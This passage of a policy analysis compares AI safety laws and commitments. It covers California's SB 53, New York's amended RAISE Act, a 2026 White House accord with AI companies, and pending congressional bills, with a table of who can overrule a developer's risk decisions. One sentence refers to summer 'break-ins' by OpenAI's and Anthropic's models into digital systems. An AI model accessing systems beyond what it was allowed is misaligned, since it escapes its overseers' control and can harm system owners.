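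A law that makes a company follow its own framework turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A company can be penalised for exceeding a firm limit on risk, whereas a framework that only requires risk to be "acceptable" is very hard to break. Companies can also keep their stricter promises in another document. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has written the missing standard appears only in its Preparedness Framework. California therefore probably could not penalise OpenAI for breaking that promise, although it might act if OpenAI misled the public about it.

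New York came closer to limiting the risk a developer may accept. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

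The ban would have let a court decide that a developer had accepted too much risk. But nobody had defined "unreasonable" for a danger with no past cases, so a developer could not have known in advance whether it was allowed to release a model. Courts do apply the word to other products, though, usually by looking at whether a safer alternative was available at a sensible cost. If a model lacked a classifier, they could have looked at whether the developer could have added one at a sensible cost.

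As amended, the RAISE Act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The office could criticise a company's decision to accept a risk, but it has no general power to reverse that decision.

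### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice-president said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

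The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
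| January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to have an independent board committee check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. The technical controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording fits the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models better than deliberate misuse by customers.

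An outside auditor could still improve decisions about residual risk, for example by finding lapses like the one in Anthropic's biological classifiers. But none of the published milestones requires a company to state its residual risk, explain why it accepts that risk, or act on the auditor's findings. A company that missed every deadline would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure.

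### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to give the federal government more power over AI. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

By early December there were three further proposals under which the government could block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and that none would override stronger state laws:

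- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harm their models cause to outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but set no binding federal safety standards.

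None of these proposals is law. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

The table compares the rules in force, the voluntary accord and the December proposals.

| | Must the developer state the residual risk? | Must it justify accepting the risk? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, backed by the AI Act | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, with the conditions under which the justification fails | The European Commission, usually after release |
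| SB 53 | It must summarise its risk assessments, but need not rate what remains | No | Nobody; the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Much as in California | No | Nobody; the state can seek penalties for breaches |
| White House Accord | Not in the published milestones | Not in the published milestones | Nobody |
| December proposals in Congress | It would depend on the regulator's evaluations | In effect yes under the MONITOR Act, to get approval | A federal regulator; before release under the MONITOR Act |

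Requiring approval before release would be the largest change, because someone outside the company would have to agree before the public bears the risk. It would also delay useful models, including those that defenders need to find software flaws before attackers do. The length of the delay would depend on the regulator's staff and on what it asked for. Without an agreed level of "acceptable" risk, the regulator would have to make the same judgment that developers now make for themselves, though without their financial interest in the launch.
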